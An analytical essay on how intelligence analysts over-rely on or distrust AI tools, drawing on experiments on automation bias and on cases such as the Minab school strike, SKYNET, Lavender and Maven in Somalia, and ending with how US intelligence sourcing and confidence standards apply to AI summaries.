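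Some of these are good reasons to change one's mind about a tool. Poorly labelled training data can make its output worse, and confirmation from another unit is evidence if that unit reached its answer independently. A team's habit of using a tool is weaker evidence. If each member trusts it because the others do, ten satisfied users may provide no more evidence than one.

Trust can also depend on things unrelated to accuracy. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, quotes a user who would trust an AI more if its interface were sleek and organised, and who said this was "not even the algorithm". Another user used the tool less because they had to spend hours a day searching reports for relevant information. A better interface might increase the first user's trust and the second's use of the tool, even if the answers were no more accurate.

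The interviews cover a small sample of events that participants chose and recalled from memory. Their accounts explain why people's trust changed, but cannot show whether each change was justified. Dorton himself notes that some of the cases may simply be about the tool's performance.

### Conditions that push reliance the wrong way

The best recent experiments with chatbots tested the general public on puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people problems with an obvious but wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and to confidently give the obvious wrong answer to others.

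In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the problems. People with access solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they repeated that answer in 80 per cent of cases. That figure exaggerates the harm, because many of them would have given the same obvious answer without the chatbot. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure, but it includes cases where people never opened the chat, so the harm when they did was probably about twice as large.

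#### Time pressure

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per problem and others had no limit. The time limit cut the share of right answers from 47 to 33 per cent on problems without the chatbot. But participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about equally often with the limit (72 per cent of the time) and without it (75 per cent).

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who received AI advice switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds also showed less of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the reason. Neither study resembles a long analytic task, in which an analyst short of time may not open the sources at all.

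#### Fluent text

Researchers often warn that well-written answers seem more credible than they are. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent and potentially persuasive language adds to the older risk of automation bias. This is plausible. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The deepCOM soldiers' confidence did not rise in the same way. But Shaw and Nave compared people with and without a chatbot, so their result does not isolate the effect of fluency. To do that, researchers would have to give analysts the same claims in polished prose and in rough notes, and no such experiment with analysts seems to exist.

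#### A default answer

People are more likely to leave a mistake in place if the software has already filled in an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when doing so took extra effort. An analyst reviewing the match between M. Tolin and Marek Tolin might face the same problem if confirming the merge takes one click but separating the two men means editing every link.

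Procedures can also make reliance on automation the default. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings.

#### Many outputs per person

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military research, which found that people were especially likely to skip checks when they had a lot to attend to. This suggests analysts will check less as they each handle more AI outputs, but no study seems to have tested this by varying how many outputs intelligence analysts receive.

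According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate tool may still leave fewer errors overall. For example, if an old tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 links and an analyst catches half, 10 remain. If a new tool makes 5 and the analyst, now less watchful, catches only 1, 4 remain. But the analyst may be just as inattentive after an update or an adversary's deception makes the tool less accurate.

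#### Rare feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants learned after each problem whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. This group rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without feedback or bonuses. It also accepted slightly more of the right answers, 92 per cent compared with 88. The participants had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious in general.

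The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused this. Even with both, people followed most of the wrong answers. Analysts are in a worse position, because they may never learn whether a link was true.

### True warnings that nobody acts on

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Wood blames poor teamwork, which is compatible with this account. On either account, more suspicion of the machine would not have saved the aircraft.

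Ignoring correct AI output attracts less attention than automation bias, partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An analyst who ignores a true warning may also leave no trace of the mistake. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls such missed opportunities "undertrust".

False alarms are a common reason analysts trust a tool too little. Suppose a tool flags 100 shipments a month as possible arms deliveries, and 10 of them are. An analyst who has checked several innocent shipments in a row may stop looking and miss all 10. At half an hour per check, going through the whole list takes 50 hours, or five hours for each real delivery. That may be too much for a routine search, but it's worth the time if a delivery would allow an attack. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring the tool.

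Dorton and Harper describe how one false alarm damaged trust between people. During an exercise off Virginia, a junior sailor reported an aerial threat, and the ship nearly went to battle stations before an officer realised that the threat could not be there. The software automatically gave each contact the most dangerous identity it could not rule out, and the sailor did not know about this setting. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to win it back. If they had reported a real threat in those months, the officer might have hesitated.

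### What training and interface changes have done

The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but the study did not randomly assign cadets to receive AI training. The sailor's mistake suggests that modest training in how a tool's settings produce its answers would probably help.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first and members of the public still followed wrong AI advice almost a fifth of the time. Feedback combined with payment also helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment. An agency could give analysts some feedback by mixing in old links it already knows to be true or false with those in their queues, although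 analysts might learn to recognise them.

Giving users more to read does not always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which people who could see the steps a language model had taken became more critical but also more overloaded, and the combined performance of people and AI did not improve. Explanations in general have had mixed effects on how much people rely on AI.

Removing information can fail too. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, added eight interviews with AI users, four of them in defence and intelligence. One interviewee described an upgrade that took away the raw data and angered many users, who had relied on faint signals in it to notice what the AI was missing. Dorton and Stanley suggest finding ways to show users such data only when they need it.

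Deciding before seeing the tool's output takes time, so an analyst can't do it for everything. For the match between M. Tolin and the director of Ostra Components, the analyst would need only a minute to read the driver's one-sentence report before seeing the software's score of 0.7. But deciding first on a summary of 400 documents would require doing most of the work the analyst wanted the tool to do.

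## Strikes and target lists built on faulty records or links

An analyst who skips a check on a tool's output may never learn whether the check would have caught an error. In a few cases, journalists and investigators have reconstructed part of what went wrong. The most important recent case is the US strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where an outdated record seems to have mattered more than any text an AI wrote. Other cases involve software that scored people by their contacts and movements.

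### The school in Minab

#### What is documented

The strike came on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

A UN fact-finding mission published its report on 17 September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and analysis of the munitions. They found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second killed many of them. Weapons specialists identified a Tomahawk cruise missile. Shalev notes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war.

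The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the naval base next door. On that finding, the error came before the launch, in the choice of target or the information behind it. The planners may not have known the building was a school, since the target list could have misidentified it.

That information should have included details visible in satellite images. The school is less than 100 yards from the base and used to be inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found a wall appeared between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

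The United States has come close to accepting responsibility but has not done so. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. Bloomberg Government reported that on 19 May Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the Pentagon's investigation was "coming to an end". Shalev writes that Cooper said the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected this finding. In their replies in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they criticized the Human Rights Council but did not offer another account of the strike.

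#### What unnamed officials say

The public has not seen the Pentagon's own review, which could settle many of the remaining questions. An official told Egypt Independent that independent investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that the delay since then was because failures going back years needed further study. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon does not seem to have released it since.

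Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), in a partisan newsletter, and *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), in the Ukrainian outlet Focus, both retell that investigation. Their agreement on the main points therefore does not make those points more certain.

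According to these accounts, US military databases had listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility for years, and nobody had updated the entry. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Planners used the main database to choose targets, so the correction never reached them.

The same officials also said that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. They said Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The order for a very large first assault, they said, also left less time to check each target than in earlier wars.

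Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). The targets went on the strike list anyway. If this is accurate, commanders had been told the data was old. But a warning about a whole list doesn't identify which entry is wrong, and officers under pressure to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day could easily treat it as routine.

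#### What Maven contributed

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials have said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System in the campaign to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Erfan, Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Neither statement establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target.

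The role of language models is even less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets directly. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

The most specific allegation, reported by Калинин, is that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, but it gave no such warning about Minab. Staff who took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound would have made an error of omission, one form of automation bias.

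Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. Both accounts could be true, because software can work as its maker intended while its users believe it checks something it does not. If so, it matters who told the staff what Maven checked and whether its screens made this clear, but none of the public accounts covers either point.

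#### Would it have happened without AI?

A staff working with paper maps and the same database could well have chosen the same building, because the record was already wrong, the 2019 note was in the wrong system, and a naval base was an obvious target for the first day of a war. Officials told The New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have resulted from new technology and was probably a common human one. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and his article describes the initial rush to blame AI as mistaken. The cuts to civilian-harm staff are another cause unrelated to software.

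These arguments are strong against the claim that AI picked out a school by mistake, but weaker against the claim that AI made such mistakes more likely to get through. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries in a database wrongly list a civilian building as military. A staff that prepares 100 targets a day will come across about one of these errors daily, and a staff that prepares 1,000 will come across about ten. If the slower staff checks carefully and catches eight in ten, while the faster staff hurries and catches three in ten, the slower staff will miss about one error every five days and the faster staff about seven a day, even though the software created none of them. Albergotti similarly warns that automation could, in the worst case, produce deadly errors at scale.

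The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether a slower review would have caught this error. That would require knowing who looked at the entry, for how long, and what they would normally have checked in an earlier campaign. The Pentagon's review may well include this information. For now, the best-supported reading is that stale data was the main cause, and that speed and misplaced reliance on Maven may have removed chances to catch it. The claim in Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is stronger than what the article itself reports.

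#### What an explanation would have had to show

The link between the school and the base no longer held, and the missing fact was that nobody had confirmed it since the wall went up. If a planner had queried Maven about why the building was on the list, it might have displayed that the main database classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That explanation would have been faithful, meaning that it stated what produced the output, but almost useless, because it would have repeated the error.

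A better explanation would have shown a recent image beside the entry and, if the database recorded it, the date somebody last checked the building's use. A planner who saw a football pitch and playground markings would have had good reason to stop. The 2019 note would have been even more useful, but no explanation based only on the main database could have included it, so better explanations depend on better connections between databases as well as better displays.

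The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both databases, MIDB and MARS, and that the move from MIDB to MARS was late. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, an agency spokesperson did not directly address them and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

#### More AI to check the intelligence

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies "that human review missed", according to Erfan. The change is evidence that such a check was technically possible. It is weaker evidence that the company fixed its own fault, which Erfan takes it to prove, because companies often improve a product after an accident whether or not the product caused it.

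According to The Decoder, targeting experts hope that software could automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative to use AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a move in this direction.

A public map is at least independent of the military record, unlike a second AI that rereads the same database, but someone still has to review the targets that the check flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are misclassified, and the check flags 9 of them along with 5 per cent of the rest, or about 59 in all. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 30 hours, or three hours for each member of a team of ten. One person, which is all Central Command's civilian-harm team had by Bloomberg's account, could not finish before the next day's strikes. None of these accounts gives test results for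 the new functions.

### People scored by their links

#### SKYNET and the journalist

The faulty record in Minab was about a place. The US National Security Agency used its SKYNET programme to look for people, specifically al-Qaeda couriers, in mobile phone data from Pakistan. In 2015 The Intercept published slides about the programme that Edward Snowden had leaked. The software compared the movements and calls of millions of phone users with those of a few known couriers, checking for signs such as frequent SIM card changes, visits to certain cities and travel with particular people.

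One slide used Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as an example of someone with a high score. It labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and also listed his employer. Zaidan denied belonging to the group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work required him to visit the places and contact the people that interested the agency.

The slides show that SKYNET gave a journalist a high score, but not that the software produced the label. The label may have come from an older record, because the slides also show a watch-list number for him. They do not show that the agency acted on his score. Ars Technica suggested in 2016 that the programme might be killing thousands of innocent people, but the published documents do not connect SKYNET's scores with particular strikes.

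They do support a narrower worry that, because couriers are so rare, most of the people flagged would not be couriers. In the agency's best test result, the software missed half the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.008 per cent of other people. Among 55 million phone users, that rate would produce about 4,400 false alarms. Even if 2,000 of those users were couriers, fewer than one in five people flagged would be a courier. The test used only seven known couriers, so the true error rates could be quite different.

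The slide gave Zaidan's job, but analysts also needed to know how often journalists who cover armed groups produce the same pattern of travel and calls. If reporters and couriers are about equally likely to produce it, the pattern gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Explaining the score by listing his journeys and calls would not have helped much. Even a complete and accurate list might have seemed more incriminating to a reader than the score alone.

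#### Lavender

In April 2024, *Lavender*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, described a system of the same name that the Israeli army used in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Clues included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. At its peak, the officers said, the system marked about 37,000 people.

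According to the same officers, the army approved the system after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding that it had marked about 90 per cent of them correctly. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of wrongful deaths. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the records the checkers used. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

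The army disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two sides' disagreement is partly about what to call the system. A database that cross-references sources could also rank people, and the army could have required independent examinations that some officers did not carry out. It is more important to establish what the analysts looked at before approving a strike. The army's rules and six interviews are not enough to establish this, although the interviews are serious evidence that at least some checks were very brief. Records of what analysts opened and how often they rejected a name would be much better evidence.

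The officers' examples of mistakes included people who had the same name and nickname as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. In the phone cases, every call in the record could be real and the score could follow correctly from the calls, yet they would be about the wrong man, a failure of entity resolution. An explanation would have needed to include when the phone changed hands, or at least that nobody had confirmed who was using it now. Giving only "this number contacted three known militants" would have hidden the weakest part of the evidence, the link between the number and the person.

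The officers also said that the army had at times used a broader definition of a militant, which added people such as police and civil defence workers to the list. An analyst therefore needed to know what the score measured as well as what raised it, because a score of 80 could refer to membership of an armed unit or only to some connection with Hamas.

#### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

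In March 2025, The Guardian and +972 reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. Public models handled the spoken dialects in these conversations poorly. A former officer who worked on the project had said publicly that the developers tried to collect all the Arabic text Israel had ever held. According to the reports, the model was meant to answer questions about people under surveillance. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had deployed it. The army would not discuss the details.

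No report has tied a particular strike or arrest to this model, but its design could hide errors. A search tool can retrieve an intercepted call and show it to the analyst, whereas training uses the calls to adjust billions of numbers inside the model, with no record of which calls shaped a particular answer. If the model then produces a claim that a man works for an armed group, that claim may come from a joke, an old rumour or another man's call.

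The analyst would lack the call behind the statement, with its date and speakers. The developers could supply it by combining the trained model with a search of the original calls. The model would then mainly help with the dialect, and the analyst could listen to the conversation. An explanation the model wrote afterwards would be a poor substitute because it might not give the real reason.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

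Single cases can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, which Airwars published on 18 November. The Intercept ran a version the same day, titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Both present the same analysis by Shabibi, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The analysis takes the date the tools arrived from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Manson reports that the US military introduced Maven's software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, after training it on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. This was the object-recognition software, not the Maven Smart System. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

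Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. The second finding is stronger. Advocates of military AI often say it makes strikes more precise, and if that had greatly reduced harm there, one might expect the figures to show some sign of it.

The rise does not show that Maven caused it. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. More strikes can kill more civilians even when each one is safer. For example, 20 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each cause 10 deaths, while 50 strikes that kill an average of 0.3 each cause 15. Groups that record casualties may also have found more casualties as they paid closer attention to the country.

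A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. It would also have to count any strikes that happened only because Maven found a target. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't know which strikes used the software or what it contributed to each. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms in Iraq and Syria is still classified, and the public has no strike-by-strike record for Somalia.

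Shabibi describes one strike for which some of that information is public. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and badly injured their friend Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

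If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and an explanation that highlighted the vehicle's outline in the video would also have been accurate. But the commander needed to know who was in the vehicle and whether it had anything to do with the raid, and a vehicle detector has no information about either. The weak link was the inference that the people inside were a threat, which a person had to make, probably within seconds.

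### Does a person's approval show control?

In each of the strikes described here, people made the decision, not the software, at least officially. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 disputed how much this proves about human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

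Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA argued that when AI speeds up the steps before a strike, it becomes hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that people who use autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the directive is about weapons, and the witnesses were worried about software that shapes a decision earlier. For example, a commander with full control of a Tomahawk may not know that the target record is ten years old.

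An approval button identifies a person who can refuse a recommendation and must answer for the decision, and a system without one would be worse. A quick approval is not always careless, since the person may be confirming work that colleagues spent days on, but it doesn't show that anyone did that work. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong and the errors fall at random. An officer who approves 50 in a row has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of having approved no errors. A long run without a refusal would therefore suggest that the officer is not filtering out mistakes, even if the procedure requires officers to do so.

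Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether people can audit its decisions afterwards. He warned that small changes in the input can greatly change the output of such systems, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex one reached a recommendation.

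Investigators can sometimes audit a strike without that reconstruction. In the Minab case, they could use a log of which record the planners opened, what date and images appeared with it, how long they looked at it, and whether Maven displayed any warning. From this they could judge whether the person who approved the target had a realistic chance of discovering that it was a school, though the log would not explain how any model works.

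## What intelligence standards require an analyst to show

A log of what a planner opened and saw is useful only if investigators also know what the planner should have been able to see. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, the United States and Britain both wrote rules for what a human analyst's assessment must show its reader. These rules mostly cover sources, uncertainty and reasoning, and an analyst can apply nearly all of them to an AI summary without knowing how the model works.

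### Which rules are in force

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issues directives to them. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out what a good assessment contains, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206.

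ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, in a copy saved on 30 July 2026, lists all three and no later directive on AI. It carries a notice that the policies are under review. ODNI has stopped updating that website, so later changes would not appear there. The amendments printed with Directive 203 concern training and the official who handles complaints, not what an assessment must contain.

Directive 206 applies only to certain finished products sent outside the agency, so it doesn't cover a summary on an analyst's own screen. If the analyst copies a sentence from the summary into such a product, that sentence needs proper sourcing. Under Directive 505, staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings. Agencies must keep data traceable from input to output, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".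 They must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. All three directives apply to the intelligence community as US law defines it, so an operations staff that chooses targets in Maven may fall outside them.

A more detailed standard on citing AI dates from December 2024. Federal News Network reported that it covers generative models, and quoted a trainer of open-source analysts who said it also applies to all-source analysis. Pangea Research, which explains the rules to investigators outside government, says the standard treats an AI tool as a source. The analyst has to give readers enough detail to judge what the tool contributed, because a different prompt, setting or model version can change the result. These details help readers, but a model's name and prompt are not evidence that a missile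 part reached the 14th Brigade. Under Directive 206, analysts should cite the most original usable source, so the analyst still has to cite the customs record.

Britain's standards come from its Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. They have eight components, according to Duffield's *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence*. One is rigour, which means using suitable methods and being able to show coherent reasoning. NATO sets out its scales for likelihood and confidence in joint doctrine.

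### Nine questions for an AI summary

Directive 203 contains nine standards for the way analysts write assessments. Each one suggests a question about an AI summary.

| Standard | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|
| Sources | Can I see who reported each link, how they knew and how old the information is? |
| Uncertainty | Can I see how likely the conclusion is, how good the evidence is and what causes the doubt? |
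| Evidence and assumption | Can I tell the links that a source reported from those that software inferred? |
| Alternatives | What else would explain the same reports? |
| Relevance | Is this an answer to the commander's question, or just something the search found? |
| Argument | Do the cited reports support each sentence, and where is the evidence against it? |
| Change | What is different from our last assessment, and why? |
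| Accuracy | Is the claim definite enough for somebody to find out later whether it was true? |
| Visual information | Can I see the strength and date of each link on the chart? |

AI has made it harder for analysts to explain changes in their analysis. If a summary differs from the last one, the analyst needs to know whether a new report or a new model caused the difference.

### Sources and their grades

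Directive 206 requires a citation wherever a specific judgement depends on a source. The source's relevance should be clear to a reader who opens it, and if it isn't, the analyst has to explain it in the text. The citation for "Tolin works with Velin Transport" would not meet this requirement, because the cited report only describes two things happening at one depot.

Analysts must also describe anything about a source that affects a particular judgement, including its access, possible bias and motives. If they substantially change the original report's description of a source, for example from "a driver half a mile away at dusk" to "an eyewitness", they must say so and give a reason.

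The directive strongly encourages analysts to include a short statement about their sources as a group, including which ones matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. Readers of the Curveball reports lacked that information. The directive also tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources. Agencies must keep a record of short-lived sources, such as an unsaved chat transcript, for at least a year. Saving a language model's answer would also be sensible, because the same question may get a different answer later.

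Many armed forces, including those in NATO, also grade individual reports using a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
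| F: nobody can judge | 6: nobody can judge |

Analysts rate a source's reliability separately from the credibility of the information because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. If a usually reliable officer reports that the guidance unit went to the 14th Brigade, but other information makes this doubtful, the report is rated B4. If a smuggler who often lies reports the same thing and other information makes it probable, the report is rated D2. The analyst might ask the officer how he knew, but would look for a more reliable source than the smuggler.

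Software that turned the letters into numbers and averaged each report's two grades would give both reports a 3, and the analyst would no longer know what to do about either. It would also rank a new source, graded F, below a known liar, graded E, although F only means that nobody has a basis for judging the source. A program that counted copies as confirmation could raise a report's grade to 1 even if every copy came from the same smuggler. An AI summary should therefore keep the two grades separate and show what confirmed the information.

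### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks a statement is, and confidence is how good the analyst thinks the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. The table compares the US terms for likelihood with NATO's 2016 terms, which Nitzl and colleagues used in the deepCOM experiment. NATO may have revised its scale since then.

| US term | Per cent | NATO term for the same range |
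|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 | Highly unlikely |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 | Highly unlikely below 10, then unlikely |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | Unlikely up to 40, then even chance |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 | Even chance |
| Likely | 55–80 | Even chance up to 60, then likely |
| Very likely | 80–95 | Likely up to 90, then highly likely |
| Almost certain | 95–99 | Highly likely |

The same probability can get different labels on different scales. When the analyst allowed for a second company, the probability that Tolin was helping to arm the brigade came to 0.44. An American analyst would call that "unlikely", a NATO analyst would call it an "even chance", and on Britain's usual scale it would be a "realistic possibility". A tool that writes for a coalition should show the number, or at least name its scale.

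Analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low, without percentages. On the NATO scale, confidence is high when the information is good, comes from several kinds of collection and allows a clear judgement. It is moderate when the evidence is open to several interpretations, or is plausible but uncorroborated. It is low when the information is fragmentary or comes from collection of doubtful reliability.

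Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A sentence such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could confuse a hurried reader, who may remember only "high" and "attack".

One percentage from a model can't show both how likely a judgment is to be right and how much evidence supports it. Suppose two programs each give a probability of 0.7 that two records describe the same man. The first bases this on 1,000 similar matches that people have checked, of which 700 were right. The second has only ten checked matches, of which seven were right. If the next ten matches for each program all turn out to be wrong, the first program's success rate falls to 69 per cent and the second's to 35 per cent.

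A range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.9", would show some of that difference. It wouldn't show whether the doubt came from a lack of similar cases, a poor witness or two contradictory reports. Under the directive, analysts should explain the causes of uncertainty.

The percentage may also measure something other than the likelihood of an event. Extraction software might give 98 per cent confidence that a captured logbook contains the statement "unit delivered to 14th Brigade". That figure refers only to whether the software read the page correctly. It doesn't account for the possibility that somebody forged the logbook, so an analyst would be badly wrong to report it as the likelihood of delivery.

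### Assumptions, alternatives and what would change the judgement

ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must distinguish both from the underlying intelligence. A link inferred by an AI tool is closest to a judgement, although no analyst has made it yet. The analyst must examine the link and either adopt it or leave it out. They can't present it as something a source reported.

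Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. This is difficult with an AI summary because the assumption may be in the question put to the tool. An analyst who asks "How does Marek Tolin supply the 14th Brigade?" has already assumed that he does.

Directive 203 requires analysts to identify and assess "plausible alternative hypotheses." A language model can list ten other destinations for the missile part in a few seconds, but the analyst needs to know which reports would help choose between them. A report that places the part with the brigade would help, but the customs record doesn't because it fits a civilian factory equally well. A useful summary would explain this difference. A search that returns only passages similar to the question probably won't find the evidence for the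 factory.

The directive's standards on uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives all call for indicators, meaning events or facts that would change the judgement. When a judgement rests on a chain of reasoning, good indicators usually concern the weakest link. Indicators also give collectors something to look for.

### The missile-part conclusion, written twice

An AI summary of the chain might read:

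> Marek Tolin's company, Ostra Components, supplied a missile guidance part to the 14th Brigade.

An analyst who followed the standards might write this, with invented sources:

> A part from Marek Tolin's company, Ostra Components, is unlikely (about 30 per cent) to have reached the 14th Brigade in a missile guidance unit. We have low confidence in this judgement because its last two steps each depend on one uncorroborated item. A company register we checked this month lists Tolin as director (1), and a customs record shows that Ostra shipped the part on 4 May (2). Software matched a photograph of the part to a known guidance unit, but no engineer has examined it (3). In an intercepted call, a man we have not identified said that a guidance unit had gone to the brigade (4). We assume that the unit in the call contained this part. If it did not, we know only that Ostra exported a part that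 may suit a missile. The part may instead have gone to a civilian manufacturer or to another brigade. The customs record fits all of these explanations, and only the call favours the 14th Brigade. An Ostra serial number on a captured unit would greatly raise the likelihood, while delivery papers from a civilian factory would lower it. If the part did reach the brigade, a loss of supplies from Ostra could delay its missile repairs. This is our first assessment of Tolin.

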